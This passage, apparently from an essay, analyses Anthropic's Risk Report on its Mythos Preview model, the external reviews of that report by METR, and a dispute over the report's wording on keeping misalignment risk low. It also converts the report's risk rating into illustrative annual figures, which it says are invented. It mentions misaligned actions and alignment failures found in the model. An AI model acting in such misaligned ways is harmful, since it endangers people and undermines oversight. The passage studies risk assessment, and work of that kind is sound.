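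The same split appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to one sign of acceleration. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

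These reviews deserve different amounts of weight. For the November one, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but it asked for no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without changing any conclusions.

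Anthropic deserves credit for making this kind of checking possible. METR could find a miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had shared the material behind the summary. In the reports, Anthropic names specific pathways to harm, grades the safeguards on each, and admits errors that an outsider would have struggled to discover. The April update also has a dated list of corrections, with the revised sections and a brief description of the changes.

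### A challenge in numbers

One of those corrections followed a public exchange. In the version of 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it believed it had "an achievable path to doing so". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, did not think Anthropic had such a path if AI progressed as fast as the company expected. He took "achievable" to mean more than 10% likely, and "low" to mean that the total existential risk Anthropic imposes stays under 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would judge it in advance.

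Greenblatt also thought that Anthropic would probably avoid causing a catastrophe. The two views are consistent, because a company that imposes a 10% risk of catastrophe is still 90% likely to avoid one.

Anthropic replied that it had meant only a path to fixing the particular alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview. On 10 April it changed the sentence to say that, for at least those failures, there was "an achievable path to significant improvement". This replaced a claim about the future level of risk with one about progress on known problems. The new claim is easier to defend, but "significant" has no stated size either. Anthropic also kept the statement that it would need to speed up its work "if we are to keep risks low" without saying what "low" means.

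The figures made the disagreement easier to locate. Someone defending the original sentence could have argued that the odds of success were better than 10%, that a risk of 3% still counts as low, or that a reasonable evaluator would put the risk well below Greenblatt's estimate. Each argument would need different evidence. Greenblatt's 2% can't define Anthropic's labels, though, because it covers all the risk the company might impose while building much more powerful AI, whereas the April rating covers one model.

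### Converting the April rating

The April rating covers the risk that Mythos Preview's own misaligned actions substantially enable a significantly harmful outcome. It applies to heavy use inside Anthropic and access for a few outside partners. The rating has no time period, so this calculation assumes one year.

The baseline is the riskiest earlier model, presumably Opus 4.6, whose risk Anthropic had called very low but not negligible. An outsider might take that to mean anything from 0.001% to 0.1% a year, though these limits are invented. Anthropic didn't give the ratio of the newer model's risk to the baseline, so the listener has to start from a prior. The prior's spread, s, is also invented, but 0.5 is more reasonable than the 0.1 that would suit near-identical versions, because the two models differed more than successive releases usually do. Given the claim that the newer model is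 riskier, the 90% range for the ratio is about 1.1 to 9.5. The last column compares the result with an invented limit of 0.05% a year.

| Opus 4.6's annual risk | Mythos Preview's annual risk | Added risk, in percentage points | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0011% to 0.0095% | 0.00008 to 0.0085 | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.011% to 0.095% | 0.0008 to 0.085 | Depends on the ratio |
| 0.1% | 0.11% to 0.95% | 0.008 to 0.85 | No |

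The largest figure for added risk is more than 10,000 times the smallest, but combining the extremes exaggerates the spread. If the baseline range is also a 90% range and the two quantities are independent, the 90% range for the added risk is about 0.0004 to 0.24 percentage points, which still spans a factor of several hundred. The middle of that range is about 0.01 points, or one extra harmful outcome every 10,000 years.

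Every figure in the table fits the sentence "Very low, but higher than for previous models" if "very low" includes risks of nearly 1%. A reader who takes "very low" to mean at most 0.1% can rule out the bottom row, because any ratio above 1 would put Mythos Preview above that limit. Defining "very low" would therefore narrow the range even if Anthropic never estimated any individual model's risk.

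Uncertainty about the ratio and uncertainty about the baseline each widen the range of possible added risk by a factor of about 100. If Anthropic had written that the risk had at most doubled, the highest added risk in each row would be about 13 times the lowest, and Mythos Preview would fall within the limit in both the top and middle rows. If Anthropic had given an order of magnitude for Opus 4.6's risk, the reader would know which row applies.
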